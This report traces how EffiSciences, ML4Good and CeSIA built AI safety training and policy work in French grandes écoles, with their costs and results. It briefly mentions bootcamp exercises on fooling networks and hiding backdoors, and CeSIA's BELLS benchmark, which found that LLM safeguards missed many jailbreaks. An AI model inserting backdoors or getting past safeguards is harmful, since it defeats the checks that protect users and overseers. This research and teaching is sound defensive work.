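# EffiSciences and AI safety field-building in the French grandes écoles

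## How EffiSciences began in French elite schools

EffiSciences is a French non-profit that tries to steer students and researchers towards problems it considers urgent. A small group around the École normale supérieure (ENS), one of the country's most selective schools, started it in January 2022. It took up AI safety, biological risks such as pandemics, and climate change. AI safety, meaning research and policy work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, soon became the largest of the three. That work led to the creation of ML4Good, which runs residential bootcamps, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety centre in Paris.

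This kind of activity is usually called field-building. Field-builders bring people, courses, jobs and institutions into an area of research or policy, and mostly leave the research itself to others. People disagree about whether field-building for a whole country should begin with students in a few elite schools, professionals who already have careers, or a national centre that also works on policy and talks to the public. EffiSciences began with students, in large part because of how France selects them.

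### The schools

French higher education has two tracks. Public universities teach most students and are open, in principle, to anyone with the baccalauréat, the school-leaving certificate. The grandes écoles are smaller and more selective. Most of their students first spend two years after the baccalauréat in a *classe préparatoire*, an intensive course usually taught in a secondary school, and then sit a *concours*, a competitive examination with written papers followed by orals. The examiners rank the candidates, and each school fills a fixed number of places from the top of the list instead of admitting everyone above a set mark. Some schools, including the ENS, also admit students on their university record.

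Many grandes écoles train engineers or managers, but the four ENS (Paris, Paris-Saclay, Lyon and Rennes) train researchers and teachers. The Paris school is known as ENS Ulm, after its street. Students who enter an ENS by concours, a very hard competitive exam, at about twenty become trainee civil servants. The state pays them a salary for four years, and they owe it ten years of public service, including their years of study. They take classes in the same buildings as working research groups, and a doctorate is the normal next step. Most French winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, studied at ENS Ulm.

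For AI, the key school is ENS Paris-Saclay, south of Paris, which hosts a one-year master's programme called MVA (*Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage*, or mathematics, vision and machine learning). MVA takes students from several grandes écoles, many of whom combine it with the final year of an engineering degree, so it brings together a good part of each year's mathematically strong students who want to work on AI. Dana, Segerie and Berthet, who reviewed EffiSciences' first year of AI safety work in June 2023, called it the most prestigious AI programme in France and expected many of its students to become top researchers. They gave no figures and were raising money at the time, but their assessment is probably right given how the programme recruits.

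### What France lacked in 2022

In a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support, EffiSciences wrote that France had some of the best researchers in the world, especially in mathematics and computer science, but "didn't have any AI safety pipeline" until EffiSciences began to build one. In such a pipeline, a student hears about the problem, takes a course, does a supervised project, then finds an internship or a doctoral place. In June 2023, Dana and colleagues believed they were still the only people who had taught university courses on AI risks in France.

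Dana and colleagues contrasted AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Ethics already had academic standing in France, so a professor could teach it and find support for research on it. AI safety did not, and a student drawn to it might have to choose between the subject and an academic career. They wanted to spare students that choice by getting the more scientifically grounded parts of AI safety accepted in the best institutions.

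French laboratories had worked for decades on subjects related to AI safety, such as the mathematical verification of software. The field was therefore not entirely empty, though the founders had an incentive to describe it that way when applying for funding. But there seems to have been no route for a student at ENS Ulm or in the MVA to discover AI safety and start working on it without leaving the country, so the founders' account is believable on that narrower point.

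### The founders and their aim

Jérémy Andréoletti, then a doctoral student in computational biology at the ENS in Paris, co-founded EffiSciences. In a profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andréoletti also mentions helping to start a local effective altruism group at the school, Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of them have concluded that risks from AI and pandemics deserve far more attention. The ENS group says it runs introductory meetings, as well as projects that connect effective altruism with academic research, much like the work of EffiSciences.

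The overlap involved more than one person. Florent Berthet, the director, had earlier co-founded EA France, the national association. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had done research at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, led most of the AI projects from the beginning and later taught AI safety in the MVA. Diane Letourneur headed the biorisk unit. Siméon Campos, who often appears in accounts of these early years, helped Dana and colleagues with their 2023 review.

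Dana and colleagues described EffiSciences' mission as mobilising scientific research to overcome "the most pressing issues of the century". EffiSciences' *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor*, a form for recruiting supervisors, uses the phrase "a more involved research", probably a literal translation of the French *impliquée*, which is closer to "engaged" or "committed". The idea is that a talented student's choice of research topic matters a great deal to everyone else, but students often choose for reasons that have little to do with the consequences, such as a likeable supervisor or a fashionable subject.

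This idea was familiar in these schools. At a round table in November 2023, the president of ENS Paris-Saclay, Nathalie Carrasco, argued that the ENS must train not only excellent scientists but scientist-citizens who leave the ivory tower, answer the public's questions and inform decision-makers (News Tank, 2023). She was not talking about EffiSciences or AI safety, but students who wanted to discuss the social purpose of research were raising a subject that the management was already discussing in public.

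EffiSciences also argued for mission-driven research without tying it to any one cause. Such research starts from a problem society wants solved and works back to the disciplines it needs. Andréoletti describes a report on the subject, which was to make concrete recommendations to the various parties in French research, and a seminar that had reached its second session. This work has had far less influence than the AI courses. Andréoletti has since moved into AI policy, as head of research at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a French AI security organisation.

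### Size, money and legal character

By June 2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees. It was funded by small grants and then by one fairly large one. Open Philanthropy, a big American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, first gave it $9,600 for programmes encouraging students to do research related to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). In July 2023 it gave $205,000 for much the same purpose, according to Longterm Wiki's *EffiSciences*, which reproduces the funder's own description.

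The other funder that EffiSciences named was Lightspeed Grants, a fast-grants scheme that drew on money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the grant as $10,000 for general support. The same list includes $325,800 for a "Campos Safer AI Project", so Lightspeed was willing to fund French AI safety on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy provided about 95 per cent of the $224,600 in these three grants. That is a thin funding base for an organisation with salaries to pay, and EffiSciences reported in its Manifund application that its funds would run out at the end of April 2024.

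EffiSciences is more accurately described as a small non-profit that began among students, though people often call it a student association. Open Philanthropy called it "a university student group based in France" with the first grant. That label fits its origins and audience, but by the middle of 2023 Dana and colleagues were calling it a non-profit, it had paid staff, and it could receive a Lightspeed grant under its own name instead of through a host charity. The confusion may be partly linguistic, since *association* is the ordinary French word for a non-profit of any size.

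### The biorisk work

EffiSciences worked mostly on AI safety from early on, running bootcamps, accredited courses and hackathons in the Paris schools. Climate change seems to have been mostly a declared aim, but EffiSciences did build a programme on biological risk, which continued after the AI unit left.

It centred on a seminar at ENS Ulm. EffiSciences' autumn 2024 syllabus, *Séminaire Biorisques*, lists eleven Tuesday evening sessions between September and December: six lectures, three talks by invited speakers, a round table on infectious disease and climate change, and a final assessment session. Tristan Ruffiot, a doctoral student at the Institut Pasteur, taught the seminar using material that Letourneur and three others had written. Students from any department could enrol without prior knowledge and earn 3 of the 60 ECTS credits that make up a full year of study.

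Funders paid for work on threats to humanity's survival, but the students on the rue d'Ulm mostly got a good introduction to public health, broader than the grant descriptions might suggest. The lectures covered antibiotic resistance, diseases that pass from animals to humans, epidemic surveillance and scientific communication. Vincent Maréchal was to talk about tracking viruses in sewage, a method that a French network had used during the Covid-19 pandemic to monitor about 40 per cent of the population. Only one of the six lectures was mainly about laboratory leaks and bioterrorism, the scenarios that people worried about existential risk tend to stress.

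The assessment shows the founders' outlook more clearly. Each student had to write a four-page proposal, approximately, for a project to counter a biological risk of their choice, and the teachers marked it on the project's feasibility and the size of its expected effect. In a conventional biology seminar, students would be more likely to write a critical summary of the literature.

In March 2025, after its AI safety unit had given rise to CeSIA, EffiSciences took its biorisk teaching out of the school and ran a six-day residential bootcamp modelled on ML4Good. The fourteen participants were aged 22 to 30 and came from eight countries. Only three had a background in biology or medicine; seven came from physics, AI or engineering and four from policy. They had 14 hours of lectures, 8 of workshops and 13 of project work. Nine had heard of the bootcamp through the effective altruism community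 and only one through a university, although access to French campuses was supposed to be EffiSciences' main asset.

EffiSciences published a report on the results and corrected it in October 2025. According to the correction, nine participants had completed a project, not eleven, and two had already changed direction in their studies or work, not three. One team won second place in an international youth competition on biosecurity. Eleven participants said they intended to pursue a career in the field, though people often express such intentions at the end of an intense week together.

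EffiSciences estimated that the bootcamp had started five to ten new careers in biosecurity, at €200 to €400 each. But the bootcamp cost €6,000 in total, which comes to €600 to €1,200 per career, or €3,000 counting only the two people who had actually changed course. Even these figures leave out most of the labour, since the budget had almost nothing for the teachers, who spent about 120 hours preparing the material. The bootcamp could still have been a good use of money, because €3,000 would be a bargain for a biosecurity researcher who stays in the field and would not have entered it anyway. It is too early to know whether the participants will stay, and difficult to know whether they would have entered the field without the bootcamp.

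It is unclear what EffiSciences has done in 2026. In the October 2025 correction, it described the bootcamp material as ready for editions that year in Latin America, the United Kingdom and French-speaking Africa, and said two former participants were preparing to help run future camps. It is uncertain whether any of these plans went ahead.

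## The case for training students inside elite schools

The founders of EffiSciences never wrote out a formal argument for starting with students in elite schools. But it is fairly easy to piece one together from the funding application that EffiSciences posted on Manifund and the review that Dana and colleagues published on 30 June 2023:

1. France has excellent mathematicians and computer scientists, and trains many of them in a handful of schools.
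2. Most of them have never come across the arguments that AI could do catastrophic damage.
3. A course taught for credit in a respected school makes the subject respectable, so students can take it up without harming their academic prospects.
4. A small team can therefore start many AI safety careers for little money.

France is widely considered strong in mathematics, but it helps a small team even more that the strong students are all in the same place. CeSIA, which took over the AI courses in 2024, wrote in its launch announcement that the MVA gets the majority of French AI talent. CeSIA gave no figures, but even if the real proportion is half as high, a teacher with one lecture room there can reach a large share of the country's future AI researchers.

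It is harder to know how many of these students had missed the arguments about AI risk. Dana and colleagues thought most of them had, but did not survey anyone. They were probably right about 2022, since ChatGPT only came out in November of that year. At the end of 2026, it would be unusual for an MVA student never to have heard that AI might be dangerous, though many have probably not studied the question. Some will study it carefully and disagree with the arguments, and more teaching may not change their minds.

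The founders hoped AI safety would become as respectable in France as AI ethics already was. In its application, EffiSciences listed two likely ways to fail. AI safety, or EffiSciences itself, might get a bad reputation in France and stop attracting talented people, or students might finish their training and find no internships or jobs. The second risk bears directly on the claim about cheap careers, because a small team can persuade and teach students but cannot easily employ them.

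### A plan in four steps

Dana and colleagues called their plan ExTRA, for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. Exposure is a student's first contact with the subject, perhaps at a talk or a one-day training. In technical upskilling, the student learns enough machine learning and AI safety to attempt a project. Research comes next, usually in an internship or a doctorate. Alignment normally means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, but in this plan it also included promoting concrete measures in AI governance.

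In its first year, EffiSciences worked mainly on exposure and upskilling, and intended to leave the final steps, especially governance, to other organisations. It wanted a bigger part in research, by taking interns, opening research positions and perhaps starting a laboratory in a Paris university, but by June 2023 it had one research intern. The reasons seem mostly practical, since a few volunteers can give a talk in a borrowed lecture hall, while research requires supervisors, salaries and usually the agreement of a laboratory.

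A morning at the ENS in Lyon in January 2023 gives an example of what exposure involved. According to the programme (ENS de Lyon, 2023), EffiSciences had 45 minutes, from 8:30, to introduce *recherche impliquée*, or engaged research. Students then chose a 90-minute session on climate change, biorisks or AI safety, and Stéphanie Ruphy, a philosopher of science, lectured on the philosophical foundations of such research. The programme also included a workshop on cutting carbon emissions and a piece of interactive theatre about prevention. The school let EffiSciences in, but it seems to have treated AI safety as part of a student's civic education rather than as a science.

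### Results to mid-2023

The table gives the figures that Dana and colleagues published for each programme, covering 2022 and the first half of 2023.

| Programme | Events | Students | Cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamps | 2 | 36 | about €900 a head | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar | 3 courses | 40 | – | 5 looking to upskill, 2 due to teach the next course |
| One-day trainings | 3 | 45 | about €100 for food | – |
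| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 | 150 | about €12,000 | 3 highly involved |
| Apart Research hackathons | 4 | – | a borrowed room | 3 prizes |
| Introductory talks | – | 250 | – | about 10 still in contact |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 | 20 | – | little upskilling |

Overall, they said they had reached 700 students, of whom 30 were already turning towards careers in AI safety research or field-building. Their standard for being highly engaged was loose. It took in people doing internships or policy work, but also people who were writing blog posts or still studying, as long as they were convinced of the problem and working on it. (Dana and colleagues also converted these counts into "counterfactual full-time equivalents", an estimate of the full-time work that would not have happened without EffiSciences.)

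### ML4Good and the Lovelace groups

ML4Good was by far the most successful programme. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees spent ten days in a rented lodge in the countryside, with about seven hours of technical work a day at the beginning.

*ML for Good*, an early EffiSciences brochure in French, gives the timetable for a nine-day version of the programme. On the first day participants learned PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and used it to program an image-recognition network. On the second day they wrote the algorithms that train such networks, then tried ways of fooling a network and hiding a backdoor in one. On the third day they built GPT-2 from scratch. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it uses the transformer design, as do nearly all of today's language models.

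Participants then ran experiments on language models and spent a morning on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) and a day on interpretability (working out what a network is doing internally). The daytime sessions covered the AI safety literature only on the seventh day, and participants then started a project of their own. The evening sessions had covered AI safety throughout, with talks and summaries of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course.

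Places were free, and EffiSciences could pay for travel too. Applicants needed some coding experience and about a year of higher education that included mathematics, which is a low bar for anyone at an ENS. They also had to be very motivated and want to improve the world.

Segerie had been a teaching assistant at MLAB, a bootcamp in Berkeley run by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research. In a call for French-speaking applicants, EffiSciences described its own camp, ML4Good, as "heavily inspired" by MLAB, with similar content. But ML4Good was shorter and much cheaper. Dana and colleagues thought ten days were enough because they believed most of the value came from getting people started in AI safety, and participants could learn more machine learning afterwards.

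Dana and colleagues report that 44 per cent of participants became highly involved, at a cost of roughly €2,000 for each person who did. That is a very good result for any kind of training, even if the figure of €900 per participant leaves out some of the volunteers' work. But people who apply to spend ten days of their holidays on AI safety are often already close to becoming highly involved. The report was also written less than eighteen months after EffiSciences began, too early to know how many of the sixteen highly involved participants would stay involved.

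The value of a short camp also depends on what participants do afterwards, and EffiSciences' first attempt at follow-up failed. In November 2022 it set up the Lovelace programme, in which four groups of five students would work on AI safety projects. Most had already attended an ML4Good camp. They were to meet every week and hold one another to account, which would reduce their need for mentoring. But the groups that met remotely had trouble finding times, interacted less and soon stopped meeting. Some students lost momentum once they were on their own and gave up for lack of time or motivation. They could have asked EffiSciences for help but didn't.

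The programme was meant to need little mentoring, but the students turned out to need mentors. Dana and colleagues recommended that any future attempt set a minimum amount of work for each week, encourage weekly meetings and provide a mentor at least every three weeks. In a separate appeal, EffiSciences asked mentors for much more time, one or two hours a week for about three months with a group of one to three students. This is closer to how a laboratory would supervise an intern, and much harder to provide for many students.

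The Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, which the organisers called Frid'AIs, worked better. People met in the same place every week, listened to a talk, discussed it and then worked side by side. Nobody had to arrange a time or take the initiative, and a student who had done nothing all week could still turn up. Attendance grew in two months from a couple of people to about fifteen. Dana and colleagues did not report what those fifteen produced, so the meetings may have been better at keeping people interested than at turning them into researchers. CeSIA continued with a similar format, holding about one small event a week at ENS Ulm or online.

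### Hackathons and talks

EffiSciences held its biggest early event, a hackathon, in October 2022 with 42 AI, a group at the Paris coding school 42. About 150 students worked on robustness to distribution shift, because a model trained on one kind of data can fail when the data change. Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong, gave talks. A second hackathon on the same topic, at the Collège de France, ran remotely for two months and counted as an assignment in an AI course.

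The two hackathons cost about €12,000 and produced three highly involved people, or €4,000 per person, twice the figure for ML4Good. Dana and colleagues acknowledged that they had spent too much time and money, and that the students had struggled with PyTorch when they could have been thinking about the risks of AI. The organisers would prefer a "thinkathon" next time, but they credited the hackathons with making EffiSciences known to French institutions.

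Hackathons were much more useful for students who already knew the subject. EffiSciences hosted four for Apart Research, an organisation that runs short AI safety research contests. EffiSciences only had to book a university room, and Apart paid for the food. Teams from EffiSciences came first and fourth in a contest on interpretability and second in one on governance. None of these teams had finished and published its work by June 2023, but they had at least tried doing research, which took only two days.

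Talks were the least effective format. The organisers adapted introductory talks by Shah for students with little machine learning, and held a question-and-answer session with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. About 250 students came to the talks and around ten stayed in touch. Dana and colleagues blamed the lack of quick back-and-forth and concluded that students need one-to-one contact. The result also suggests that lack of awareness isn't the main reason talented students stay away from AI safety, since one good talk should then have done more. Talks for researchers, with speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had a different purpose and led to some collaborations among senior academics.

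### The Turing Seminar

The Turing Seminar is the founders' best evidence that AI safety can have a place in French universities. In 2022–23 it consisted of ten two-hour sessions, for which Segerie made about a thousand slides. It covered what current AI systems could do, then how they might cause serious harm, and finally interpretability. In *AI Safety 101*, Salle and Segerie describe the ENS Ulm version as a master's course based on AGI Safety Fundamentals. Dana and colleagues counted three courses in three top universities, but the MVA belongs to ENS Paris-Saclay, so there were only two schools.

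Of the 40 students, five wanted to upskill afterwards, a much lower rate than at ML4Good. Some of the gap must come from differences in who attended, since students may take a seminar for the credits but would not spend ten days at a country lodge for that reason. The founders did not think the seminar was an efficient way to get people involved, partly because students who wanted an AI safety internship in France could not find one.

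They defended the seminar on other grounds. It strengthened their credibility and their relations with the schools, which they expected to lead to more collaboration, and they argued it had proved that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the computations inside a neural network) was scientifically mature enough to teach. The claim about maturity goes too far. When a school accepts a seminar, it shows that somebody there trusted the teacher and found the material reasonable, but schools sometimes accept weak courses.

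The argument from credibility is better, but a field-builder could use it to excuse any course that recruits nobody. If courses do build credibility, the schools should later do more on AI safety, and there are some signs of this. The team got an exam on AI safety into courses that other researchers taught, and Segerie assessed students' technical AI safety projects in the MVA's course on responsible machine learning. By the time of its launch announcement, CeSIA was also contributing to an online course with ENS Paris-Saclay. All of this is teaching, though, and hosting a course costs a school much less than creating a research post.

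The next edition ended with a hackathon on 11 and 12 November 2023. EffiSciences' *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon* reports 28 projects by 44 participants. David Heurtel-Depeiges applied a technique for finding interpretable features in language models to an image-recognition network. Of 100 features chosen at random, 46 had a single meaning that a person could recognise, compared with 2 of 100 individual neurons. Two students analysed 1,644 press articles on AI safety and found that more than 80 per cent dated from 2023. Another pair responded to Segerie's published criticism of interpretability research, and Segerie replied in the comments. Most of the projects on show summarised existing work, as one would expect from a weekend, but the students had clearly read a lot.

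Enrolment has grown since the first year. Segerie and colleagues said that 100 machine-learning master's students had enrolled the year before, in a Manifund request for money to turn the course into a textbook, now called the AI Safety Atlas. The AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* page also gives about 100 a year for the two schools. The course has become shorter. The AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses* page lists a recent edition in the MVA as seven two-hour sessions plus a project. CeSIA has put the lectures on YouTube, in French.

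Segerie has taught the seminar since 2022, and a 2026 CV still lists him as its head teacher at ENS Ulm and in the MVA, so the seminar may depend heavily on one person. The CV describes it as the first accredited course on the safety of general-purpose AI in the European Union. In its earlier launch announcement, CeSIA claimed only that the course was the first in France and put a question mark after the European Union.

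The founders also condensed the seminar into a single day, with less technical detail. They liked this format a lot because it required little beyond preparing the talks and helped them find good candidates for ML4Good. They planned to hold such days regularly and to add a version on AI governance. They did not say how many of the first 45 students went on to do anything, so their optimism was mostly about the format itself.

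### What the founders learned

Their main conclusion was that kickstarting students matters at least as much as upskilling them. By kickstarting they meant getting someone to begin, and in particular to see that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. This fits their experience with the Lovelace groups, whose members mostly had the technical basics from ML4Good and still stalled. But ML4Good combined intensive teaching with intensive persuasion, and nobody ran a camp with only one of them, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Either way, their advice to give people a small research project or a job to do after an event, rather than just sending them off to learn more, is sensible.

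They also advised field-builders to "optimize for a very small number of people". AI safety had so few internships and doctoral places that only extremely able and determined students would get one, and Dana and colleagues thought an organiser could usually recognise these students in advance. If so, elite schools are a good place to look, because the *concours* has already done much of the sorting. But the *concours* selects for speed and skill in mathematics and the sciences, not for concern about AI risk or persistence after repeated rejections. The advice also depends on places being scarce, and would make less sense in a field with plenty of jobs for people who are competent but not exceptional.

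The organisers also found that students listened more to people with strong technical skills, so a field-builder has to keep learning too, starting with modest events and working up. Their outreach worked best when they connected AI safety to something a student already found interesting and showed that it could be fun. They urged others to tell the truth and be open about their uncertainties, which they thought helped in the long run.

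They said that even an academic course has to be very interactive, with exercises after each part of a lesson and sometimes ten minutes for students to argue among themselves. They also told other groups that accredited courses on AI safety are possible, and that anyone with a capable teacher could try sending a couple of emails to a university. Trying this takes little effort, but the advice may be optimistic for people without Segerie's MVA degree or friends at the ENS.

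## The case for going beyond students: ML4Good and CeSIA

Until mid-2023, EffiSciences recruited mostly from the best Paris schools. Over the next eighteen months, two organisations with different approaches grew out of it. ML4Good began recruiting people who already had jobs, in many countries. CeSIA continued to teach students but put a growing share of its effort into policy and public outreach. Both kept their ties to the founders through Segerie, who designed ML4Good's curriculum and became CeSIA's director.

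### Why ML4Good wants professionals

Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, explained the change in an interview with Gergő Gaspar. The first camps were mainly for students, but ML4Good now looks for people of any background who really want to work in AI safety, and increasingly for those with work experience. AI timelines (estimates of how soon AI will become extremely capable) were getting shorter, so the board wanted people who could contribute right away, without going through several fellowships first. Professionals are also easier to place, because many AI safety jobs are outside academia and don't suit people with a purely academic background.

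This makes sense if AI keeps advancing quickly. A student who starts a doctorate after a camp in 2026 will finish around 2030, while a civil servant or a security engineer could change jobs within months. If progress slows, a student with a forty-year career ahead may be the better investment. Oliveira gave no figures on how long either group took to find work, so the claim about placement is plausible but untested.

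ML4Good is still interested in younger people, though in its call for the spring 2026 camps it was "especially excited" about early- to late-career professionals who could contribute soon. For the later camps that year, ML4Good (2026) described some of its best applicants as early-career researchers, engineers, policy professionals and "ambitious generalists". It also wanted people who had already taken a first step, such as a university course or wide reading. So ML4Good now leaves first exposure largely to others, and a student who had just taken the Turing Seminar would still be a good candidate.

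### How the camps spread

EffiSciences ran the first camps itself, and then groups in other countries took up the format. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* (2024) reports a grant of €53,000 to Effective Altruism Germany for a ten-day camp. Open Philanthropy also gave Dandelion Labs £82,300 for two camps by ML4Good UK. The ninth camp took place in Brazil in July 2024, in partnership with the Condor Initiative. CeSIA credits that camp with starting or reviving four AI safety groups in Latin America.

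By the end of 2024, organisers had repeated the camp more than ten times, with some money from Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme. CeSIA then handed the camps to a new organisation under Nia Gardner, with a target of ten a year, and in 2025 the new organisation planned twelve. Oliveira said that before the handover people had managed one camp at a time, which probably cost more because nobody had set up routines.

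ML4Good advertised six camps in Europe, South Africa and Canada for spring and early summer 2026, and four more in Britain and France for the autumn. Each camp lasts eight days, is taught in English and has about 20 participants, who do 10 to 20 hours of preparation. Attendance is still free of charge.

ML4Good now has two tracks. The technical one still involves a lot of coding and borrows some material from ARENA, a much more technical training programme, but it also introduces participants to governance. The governance and strategy track is for people who want to work in policy, operations, media or field-building. ML4Good planned the first camp on this track for July 2025 in France, with Segerie as an instructor. About 40 per cent of its curriculum came from the technical course. The rest was to include the history of the EU AI Act and practice in talking to lawmakers and the public.

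### Selection, cost and funding

Each camp attracts 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 people and accept about 20, or roughly one applicant in seven. A written form used to be enough, but language models have made it easy to fake enthusiasm on paper, so ML4Good added a 15-minute interview. The interviewers care most about applicants' career plans and less about their technical background. This is nearly the reverse of the *concours*, where a candidate's plans hardly matter.

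Oliveira's biggest worry was finding people outside the circles that already knew about AI safety. ML4Good had not worked out where to look for them or what to say to them. It still seems to have this problem, because it posted both of its 2026 calls on forums that these circles read and asked readers to refer friends and colleagues. Dropping a student requirement is easier for an organisation than recruiting outside its usual community.

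An average camp costs €30,000. The cheapest cost about €22,000 for 20 participants, or roughly €1,100 each, and one with 26 participants cost about €40,000, or roughly €1,550 each. Salaries for teachers, assistants and sometimes a chef are the largest expense, followed by the venue. The first camps cost €900 per participant, but they relied heavily on volunteers, so the real cost may not have risen much.

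ML4Good budgets little for follow-up after its camps. Oliveira mentioned occasional meetups at conferences and some updates, but not much else. The Lovelace groups had already shown that people can stall quickly once a camp is over. Professionals who go straight into a new job will have a manager to keep them working, but those who return to their old jobs may need more help than ML4Good gives them.

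Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of ML4Good. Its grant page, *ML4Good* (2025), lists a January 2025 grant of £114,504 (about $140,000) for camps to help "early-career professionals" learn machine learning and AI alignment, and also mentions support in May 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a later grant for the same purpose of £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years. At the average price, this would pay for about 13 camps a year. The later grant is also more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave EffiSciences in its first two grants, so the funder was evidently pleased with the camps.

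### CeSIA's argument

CeSIA thinks training is necessary but will achieve little by itself. Even if researchers find good ways to make AI safe, companies still have to use them, and governments may have to require it. In its launch announcement, CeSIA wrote that many developers and policymakers, and most of the public, were "completely oblivious" to the possibility of catastrophe. It expected their lack of understanding to hold back any technical solution.

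CeSIA also calls AI safety fundamentally a coordination problem. A company that takes expensive precautions may fall behind one that does not, so it helps if everyone accepts the same rules. Some of the people a bootcamp trains might bring about such an agreement, though the bootcamp itself cannot.

France seemed a good place to try. It had Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, and offices of several large American AI companies. It had expressed strong reservations about the AI Act during negotiations, and it was about to host an international AI summit in February 2025. If the French government changed its mind about AI risk, the effects could reach well beyond France.

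CeSIA therefore chose to combine teaching, technical research, policy work and public outreach in one organisation. It argues that each helps the others:

- Teaching brings in volunteers and future staff.
- Research gives CeSIA practical knowledge for its policy advice, and a reason for public bodies to work with it.
- Outreach changes what voters think, and also what policymakers hear from their families and colleagues.
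- Policy work puts the research and the trained people to use.

Berthet made much the same case on Manifund when the AI researcher Neel Nanda asked about the range of activities. It is easy to believe that teaching leads to recruitment, as it did with CeSIA's own staff, and that research helps with policy. The link from outreach to policy is more speculative, since politicians often ignore public opinion on subjects that do not decide elections.

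CeSIA also said openly that it valued research partly for the "new narratives" it could use when talking about AI risks. This gives it a reason to prefer alarming results, so readers should check its research with some care.

### Creation and budget

CeSIA gave its creation date as March 2024 in the launch announcement and May 2024 in its first funding application on Manifund. The two dates may reflect the difference between starting work and going public. At first CeSIA was not a separate legal entity. When a reader asked how to donate, Berthet pointed them to EffiSciences' donation page and offered to set the money aside for CeSIA.

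In the application, CeSIA planned to spend $338,000 over twelve months:

| Item | Planned cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff | $212,000 |
| Research grants and internships | $50,000 |
| Talks, round tables and workshops | $24,000 |
| Offices, equipment, travel and other general costs | $52,000 |

It had already raised $150,000. Salaries averaged about $35,000 per full-time post, very little for people who could work at an AI company. Segerie was executive director and Berthet head of operations. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, led the research, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director.

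By the end of 2024 CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers. Its funders included Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In December 2025 Longview recommended it for $2 million over two years, about three times CeSIA's original annual budget. CeSIA had not yet received any of this money when it reported the recommendation.

CeSIA's work has also changed. In a 2026 CV, Segerie describes a team of seven with three tracks, all of them policy work: France, Europe and international agreements. Segerie still teaches the Turing Seminar, but CeSIA now looks much more like a policy organisation with a teaching programme than the balanced centre originally planned.

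### The Atlas and BELLS

According to Segerie's CV, more than 1,000 students worldwide use the AI Safety Atlas, the Turing Seminar's textbook, while CeSIA has elsewhere claimed thousands. Even the lower number is about ten times the seminar's yearly enrolment, though a student counted as using the textbook may have read only a chapter or two.

BELLS, short for Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards, is CeSIA's main technical project. Safeguards are software that companies often add to a language model to monitor its inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Most safety tests examine the model itself, but BELLS tests the safeguards by running them on harmful and harmless exchanges and measuring how much they catch. CeSIA was particularly interested in whether safeguards could recognise kinds of misuse they had not been trained on.

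Safeguards often failed the tests in CeSIA's BELLS project, some of which used jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its restrictions. Every safeguard caught about a third or fewer of the jailbreaks in at least one set. CeSIA presented the work in 2024 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, included BELLS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and its profile of Alexandre Variengien describes the project as a bridge between technical research and governance.

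This was useful work for a small team, but the results concern the safeguards of 2024, and current ones may be much better. The catalogue listing shows only that somebody at the OECD thought the tool worth including. A company fixing its safeguards because of BELLS, or a regulator requiring such tests, would be better evidence of influence, but CeSIA has reported neither.

### Policy in France and Brussels

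CeSIA worked on French policy mostly by bringing people together. Before the Paris summit, it held round tables with Mistral, the OECD and several French regulators, and helped organise a symposium where Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio gave talks. The final report of the summit's expert consultation cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times. This shows that the consultation's organisers read the contribution and found it useful, but the report did not bind the governments at the summit.

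CeSIA also said it was advising the government on a national body to evaluate AI systems. France opened one, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It brings together four public bodies, including the national metrology laboratory, LNE (2025), with which CeSIA said it had close links. The advice may have helped, but Britain and the United States already had similar institutes, so France would probably have created one anyway.

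CeSIA has a stronger claim to have influenced the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting, and Segerie writes in his CV that the final draft includes some of its recommendations word for word. If so, this is CeSIA's clearest effect on a policy document. However, he does not identify the passages, and many other organisations commented on the same drafts, so it is hard to tell how different the Code would have been without CeSIA.

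The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI, has since hired outside experts to help it assess the risks. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of them on specific risks. Contractors were to run workshops on how harm might occur, build tests, write a standard procedure for assessing risk and monitor new developments. CeSIA's director, Segerie, is an official evaluator for the fourth lot, on harmful manipulation, from 2026 to 2028, according to his CV. The work, with a consortium of Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, focuses on risk modelling.

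A public authority chose these contractors and is paying for their help with a law already in force, which counts for more than an invitation to speak. The work had just begun in 2026, so its effect on how the AI Office treats companies is not yet known.

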